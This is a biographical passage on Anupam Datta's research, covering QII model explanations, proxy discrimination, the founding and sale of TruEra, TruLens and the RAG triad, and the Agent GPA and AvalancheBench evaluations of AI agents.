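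Datta and Gopinath largely agree with the critics about comparison groups. They point out that asking why Jane was refused a loan when John was approved is different from asking why she was refused when other women were not. Each question needs its own comparison group, and a group that is too small gives biased answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment that shows how much the choice can matter. In that experiment, which used a related method, two common baselines, zero and the average input, gave effects of opposite sign for most inputs.

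In TruEra's *Can your approach to machine learning explainability pass these 4 key tests?*, Sen, Datta and Gopinath also distinguished explaining a score from explaining a decision. The reasons for Jane's risk score of 0.63 may differ from the reasons for her refusal, which depends on whether the score crosses a threshold. They argued that TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for one family of models, explains scores accurately but can give badly wrong explanations of yes-or-no decisions.

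### Proxies and neural networks

A model that is not given gender can still treat men and women differently, because other inputs can act as proxies. In the 2016 income model, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between predictions for men and women. QII can identify the proxies that cause such a gap, but not whether using them is unfair. Datta and his co-authors gave the example of standardised test scores, which most people accepted in university admissions even though they may be proxies for protected traits.

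Datta continued this work in 2017 with a paper on the root causes of proxy discrimination in machine-learning models. In 2018 he and his co-authors published an efficient way to find proxies in linear models, which add up weighted inputs.

QII suits inputs with a clear meaning, such as age or income, but an image-recognition model takes in thousands of pixels that mean little on their own. In 2018 Datta and his co-authors instead examined the units inside a neural network, a model made of many simple connected calculations. They used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a unit's value changes slightly. In face recognition, they identified units that respond to visual concepts such as eyes and lips. The group then applied similar methods to language models, and in 2021 showed how BERT, a widely used text-processing model, represents interactions among words.

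In 2017 Datta also began to lead a $3 million project on automated decisions, funded by the National Science Foundation. The team included Tschantz, his co-author on AdFisher, and Nissenbaum, whose theory of privacy he had expressed in formal logic at Stanford. In *Researchers Consider Ways To Add Fairness in Automated Systems* (Palepu, 2017), Datta explained that the project would automatically work out why a system harmed privacy or fairness. "These explanations then inform fixes to the system to avoid future violations," he said.

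### Founding TruEra

Datta and Sen were frustrated that companies were not building tools to prevent bias in AI. From late 2017 they discussed their research with people in industry for more than a year, and found that explanation and unfair bias had become pressing concerns there. In late 2018 mutual friends introduced them to Will Uppington, who had experience in business software. The three founded AI Lens in 2019 and later renamed it Truera, which became TruEra. Uppington was chief executive, Datta president and chief scientist, and Sen chief technology officer.

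TruEra did not yet exist in 2014, though some company databases give that as its founding year. Datta and his students began their research on bias that year, according to insideHPC's *Genesis of a Model Intelligence Platform*. Soon after TruEra was founded, the bank Standard Chartered agreed to a pilot. Several large companies followed, mostly in finance and insurance.

TruEra announced its product in August 2020, along with a first investment of $5.1 million led by the venture capital firm Greylock (insideHPC's *Truera Launches Model Intelligence Platform to Solve Machine Learning’s Black Box Problem* (2020)). In December, Truera (2020) reported another $12 million investment led by Wing VC. Menlo Ventures led a $25 million round in March 2022, bringing the total to $42.3 million (TruEra's *Series B round led by Menlo Ventures* (2022)). Revenue had grown more than fivefold in the previous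 year (SiliconANGLE's *TruEra raises $25M for its AI reliability technology* (2022)). Hewlett Packard Enterprise also invested, and the total passed $45 million (VentureBeat's *HPE invests in TruEra for AI explainability and quality management*).

TruEra's software helped companies test models during development, choose which ones to use, and monitor them afterwards. VentureBeat's *Truera raises 12 million for its AI explainability platform* (2020) names Fiddler, another Californian start-up, as a competitor.

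Sen, Datta and Gopinath illustrated the product with a model that predicted whether borrowers would default. As a borrower's debt rose relative to income, it added more to the predicted risk, as one would expect, but at extremely high levels it began to lower the predicted risk. The software calculated influence separately for each borrower, so the developers could find the cases responsible, many of which were mislabeled in the training data. This example used explanations to find a fault in the model, whereas the 2016 paper had mainly used them to account for decisions.

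TruEra also said its version of QII was significantly faster than two versions of SHAP and closer to the exact Shapley values, but it gave no figures for either claim.

### The 2021 workshop and departure from Carnegie Mellon

Datta was still an associate professor in August 2017. He became a full professor before he left Carnegie Mellon in 2022, after a period of leave at TruEra. The university's engineering college gave him its David P. Casasent Outstanding Research Award in 2018. He received a Young Alumni Achiever Award from the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur in 2020 and a Google Faculty Research Award in 2021 (Snowflake's *Anupam Datta*). In the spring of 2021 and 2022 he taught a course on trustworthy machine learning at Stanford.

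In March 2021 Datta chaired a two-day workshop on AI trustworthiness for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored it. Datta and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, moderated the first panel, on finance, health and transport. They asked the panel whether developers of other systems could adopt the "safety case" used for self-driving vehicles. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

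One of the panellists, Agus Sudjianto of the bank Wells Fargo, argued that banks should use models that people can understand directly for critical decisions such as credit approval, despite the progress in explaining other models after training. With QII, Datta, Sen and Zick had instead chosen to explain finished models, partly because restricting developers to simple ones could make predictions less accurate.

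Datta's recorded contribution to the conclusions was to note that several speakers had called for ways to assess how well AI tools generalise to the wider world (National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021)). According to the proceedings, developers who keep testing a model on new data can quickly notice when its performance declines.

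## Testing language models and agents at TruEra and Snowflake, 2023 to 2026

TruEra first worked with models that produce a score or a category, such as the one that predicted loan defaults, and QII could show which inputs had influenced the result. Companies then began to build applications on language models, and their first concern was whether the generated text was true. When one of TruEra's founders asked ChatGPT who had founded the company, it correctly named Datta but listed two unconnected people as the other founders. It also falsely said that the software company SAP had bought TruEra in 2019.

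Datta explained that language models learn from examples to produce plausible text. They do well on subjects that appear often in their training data, such as the founders of Google, but may invent answers about obscure ones. Businesses tend to ask about obscure subjects, such as how to fix a particular fault in a telephone network.

A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. This lets a user trace an answer to its source, but the system can still fetch the wrong document or misreport the right one. TruEra's first tool for finding such faults was TruLens, an open-source library that evaluates an application's intermediate results as well as its final answers. According to TruEra, thousands of developers adopted it. The company later released a commercial product.

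### The RAG triad

TruEra also introduced the RAG triad, three checks called context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance. Suppose a customer asks an internet provider's chatbot how long she has to return a router. The system retrieves a passage that reads "Customers may return a router within 30 days of delivery," but the chatbot tells her she has 60 days.

| Check | What it compares | Result |
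|---|---|---|
| Context relevance | Question and passage | Pass: the passage covers router returns |
| Groundedness | Passage and answer | Fail: the passage gives 30 days, not 60 |
| Answer relevance | Question and answer | Pass: the answer gives a time limit |

The developer can see from these results that the search worked and the language model made the mistake. If the passage had been about returning phones, context relevance would have failed, and the developer would have looked at the search instead.

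None of the three checks needs a correct answer for comparison, so a company can run them on questions nobody has answered. However, a false answer can pass all three. If the provider had cut the limit to 14 days without updating its documents, an answer of "30 days" would be relevant and grounded but wrong.

An LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another AI system's output or behaviour, can carry out each check. Judges can make mistakes, and running a large one on every answer is expensive. TruEra used smaller language models to reduce the cost of monitoring. In early 2025, after the move to Snowflake, Datta and colleagues published benchmark results for LLM judges on the three checks and a method for improving the judges.

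### Datta's case for testing

In a video interview while he was at TruEra, Datta argued that developers should test language-model applications before release and keep evaluating them afterwards. He said that the causes of failures in ordinary software are mostly in the code and are simpler to catch, whereas many of a language model's problems originate in its training data, which makes their causes much harder to establish. Software engineers could also build in days or weeks what had once taken machine-learning experts months, so many more applications would need testing.

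One of Datta's examples was a chatbot that answers in English when someone writes in another language. A small model can check whether the question and answer are in the same language. If not, the developer can often fix the problem by instructing the language model to reply in the language of the question. Datta wanted developers to assemble many such tests, suited to their application's purpose, and run them before release.

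For systems already released, Datta recommended observability, which means recording and measuring what a running system does to find and trace faults. Companies such as Datadog already sold this for ordinary software. TruEra sold testing and observability tools, so Datta had a commercial interest in the advice.

Datta agreed with the interviewer that poor testing could cause a backlash against AI, but thought users also needed education. He mentioned a lawyer who had submitted a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. He suggested that schools teach people from an early age what these systems do well and where they fail, so that they treat AI "as a copilot, not as an equal".

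### The sale to Snowflake

On 22 May 2024 Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data in the cloud, announced an agreement to acquire TruEra's "AI observability platform". In its quarterly results that day, Snowflake described the plan as buying "certain technology assets" and hiring key employees. Thirty-seven employees, including all three founders, were to move to Snowflake, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake ups its revenue forecast and buys AI observability firm TruEra* (2024). SiliconANGLE saw the purchase as an attempt to catch up with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already offered tools for evaluating language models. VentureBeat pointed to another rival, Databricks, which had bought the AI company MosaicML the year before.

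The companies did not disclose the price of the TruEra deal. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Snowflake (2025) names one large acquisition, Datavolo, at $106.8 million. Snowflake also bought two private companies, unnamed in the report, for a total of $19.2 million in cash. If TruEra was one of them, its platform sold for less than half of what investors had put into the company. The report does not confirm that TruEra was one of the two or give the deal's closing date.

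Snowflake took over development of TruLens and promised to keep it open source, although SiliconANGLE repeated InfoWorld's suggestion that the deal probably excluded it. Within weeks, Snowflake had added a way to filter out unsuitable passages and made the TruLens dashboard 4 to 32 times faster in its own tests.

Datta is now a principal research scientist at Snowflake and leads its AI research. His own work is on evaluating, optimising and securing agents that analyse data or write code. He also teaches CS 329T, a course on trustworthy AI, at Stanford. Sen became a software engineer at Snowflake, according to Snowflake's *Shayak Sen*, and continued to write papers with Datta.

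### Agent GPA

An agent can go wrong in more places than a RAG system because it chooses its own steps. In Cerebral Valley's *Snowflake AI Research is Advancing the Field of AI*, an interview from about a year after the sale, Datta said that developers need to know whether an agent made the right decision at each step, used the right tool or got stuck in a loop. Without that information, he said, debugging is "basically guesswork". He advised people new to agents to start with one that solves a single meaningful problem and to make its reasoning visible. He said speed, cost and accuracy would matter more to them than having the biggest model. He did not discuss regulation, catastrophic risk or a pause in AI development in either interview.

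In October 2025 Datta and his colleagues published a method for this kind of debugging in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which they revised in March 2026. His co-authors include Sen and John Mitchell, Datta's doctoral adviser. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. The method uses LLM judges to examine an agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its plans, tool calls and results.

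Suppose a manager asks an agent which product customers returned most often in March. The agent should select the March returns and count them by product. If it plans to count sales instead, and does so, it has carried out a bad plan correctly. If it makes the right plan but counts returns for the whole year, it has departed from a good plan. The manager may get the same wrong answer in both cases, but the developer needs to fix the agent's planning in the first and its execution in the second.

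Jia and colleagues therefore give each judge a single question:

- **Goal fulfilment:** Did the agent do what the user wanted?
- **Plan quality:** Was the plan a good way to reach the goal?
- **Tool selection:** Did the plan use the best tool for each step?
- **Plan adherence:** Did the agent follow its plan?
- **Tool calling:** Did it give each tool valid inputs and read the results correctly?
- **Logical consistency:** Did each step follow from what came before, and from the agent's instructions?
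- **Execution efficiency:** Did it avoid unnecessary steps?

The main test used TRAIL/GAIA, a public set of 117 traces in which experts had labelled the errors. The traces came from a Hugging Face research system in which a manager agent delegates web searches to a second agent. Jia and colleagues developed their judges on half of the traces and tested them on the other half, which contained 281 labelled errors. They compared these judges with a single LLM judge that looked for every kind of error at once. An error counted as located if a judge cited the step where it occurred.

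| | Found | Located |
|---|---|---|
| GPA judges together | 267 (95%) | 241 (86%) |
| Single judge | 151 (54%) | 87 (31%) |
| Single judge with a description of the agents | 154 (55%) | 138 (49%) |

The GPA judges found all 129 errors the experts had rated high-impact. They also found 46 of the 57 low-impact errors, compared with at most 17 for the single judge.

Jia and colleagues attribute the improvement to dividing the work, since describing the agents to the single judge barely helped it find more errors. But the GPA judges also had the advantage of instructions that included one or two examples of labelled errors from the development traces. In a later experiment with a stricter, automated grader, the logical-consistency judge found 58% of the errors in its category with general instructions and 84% with instructions tailored in this way. The main comparison therefore does not show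 how much of the gain came from having separate judges.

The judges also raised false alarms. Precision, the share of a judge's reported errors that counted as correct, was 88% for tool calling but 37% for plan quality, which had only 14 labelled errors. Jia and colleagues believe the true figures are higher, because the judges found some real errors that the experts had missed.

To measure agreement with people, they had the judges and a human annotator score each trace from 0 to 3. They merged the two middle scores after noticing that many disagreements were between 1 and 2. To measure consistency, they ran each judge five times on the same traces and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

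| Judge | Agreement with human scores | Consistency (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan quality | 70% | 0.63 |
| Tool selection | 87% | 0.91 |
| Plan adherence | 86% | 0.83 |
| Tool calling | 73% | 0.88 |
| Logical consistency | 88% | 0.73 |
| Execution efficiency | 36% | 0.93 |

The judges' average agreement with people was 73%. The judge for execution efficiency was the most consistent but agreed with people least often. Jia and colleagues suspect that it lowered scores for faults unrelated to efficiency. Running a judge again would not reveal this kind of mistake, because the judge would repeat it.

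A program that repeatedly rewrote the plan-quality judge's instructions raised its alpha from 0.63 to 0.81, mainly by making the scoring rules more specific. Another program adapted the judges to a different kind of agent, one that repairs software, and raised the share of logical-consistency errors found from 50% to 83% without anyone rewriting the instructions by hand. An LLM judge checked these later results, whereas people had checked the main test.

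The evidence from Snowflake's own product is much more limited. Jia and colleagues tested two of the judges on only 17 traces from Snowflake Intelligence, an agent that answers questions about a company's data. The logical-consistency judge agreed with human scores on 13 traces and the efficiency judge on 15. One different verdict would change either agreement rate by about six percentage points. The judges did find recurring errors that led to changes in the agent's design. The researchers were testing a method they had developed themselves, and most of them worked for Snowflake.

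### AvalancheBench

Agent GPA can examine an agent's work when nobody knows the right answer. In May 2026 Datta and another group of colleagues published *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which instead uses data for which they knew the answers in advance. They invented a company, decided facts about its customers and products, and generated records that reflect those facts. An agent must work out the facts from the records alone. The researchers later revised the benchmark, using prices from 29 October to calculate costs.

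The benchmark has 58 questions across three tasks, in which the agent analyses customer reviews for a clothing brand, advertising images for a travel agency, and support documents for a software company. In one travel question, the agent must determine whether polished ads get more clicks than natural-looking photos. Polished ads get 8.35% more clicks overall, but part of the difference arises because the fictional agency used them more often for popular subjects such as festivals. Among images of the same subject, the difference is 3.88%. No table lists what the images show, so the agent has to look at them to make this comparison.

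Three LLM judges grade each answer as worth 0, 1, 2 or 5 points, and the median counts. The score for a task is

score = (total points) / (5 × number of questions)

Kłeczek and colleagues tested five combinations of a language model and the agent software that runs it, three times each. CoCo is Snowflake's agent software.

| Agent software and model | Reviews | Travel ads | Support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
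| CoCo, GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Codex, GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| CoCo, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| CoCo, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

A single run of all three tasks cost $47 on average. The most expensive combination, Claude Code with Opus, had the lowest average score.

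The benchmark's name refers to the way one error can cause others. The agent receives all the questions for a task together and decides which results to reuse. In one run, Claude Code looked at a single travel image, wrote a list of twelve generic labels, and sorted all the images by that list. It therefore missed at least two of the six subjects in the images. Four later questions, on visitors' interests, budgets and creative strategy, relied on the same grouping, and the agent lost points on all of them.

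Kłeczek and colleagues traced the errors behind every answer that lost points in four of the five combinations. Errors that affected only one question accounted for 58% of the lost points. Another 13% came from errors that spread to other questions, and 29% from the answers that reused those wrong results. Each error that spread spoiled about two other answers on average.

Just over half of the lost points came from misunderstanding what a question required, such as comparing sales over the wrong months. These mistakes usually affected only one question, while errors that affected several came mostly from how agents handled text and images. Snowflake's database has semantic operators, commands that use a language model to interpret such material, but agents often used them badly or avoided them. For example, in one support question, agents were told to use the meaning of tickets and documents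 to find wrong citations. In all four combinations, agents matched keywords and reference codes instead, and missed the most common kind of wrong citation.

Misusing or avoiding semantic operators accounted for 36% of the lost points, while wrong outputs from the operators accounted for only 2.5%. Kłeczek and colleagues conclude that agents need better guidance on when to use the operators and should take more care with results that many answers depend on. Snowflake makes both the semantic operators and the top-scoring agent software, so it has an interest in these findings.

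The scores also depend on the LLM judges. All three gave the same grade to 67% of the answers. Each ranked CoCo above Codex when both used GPT 5.6 Sol, but some of their other rankings differed. Kłeczek and colleagues acknowledge that the judges could make the same mistakes, and have not yet compared their grades with those of independent human graders.
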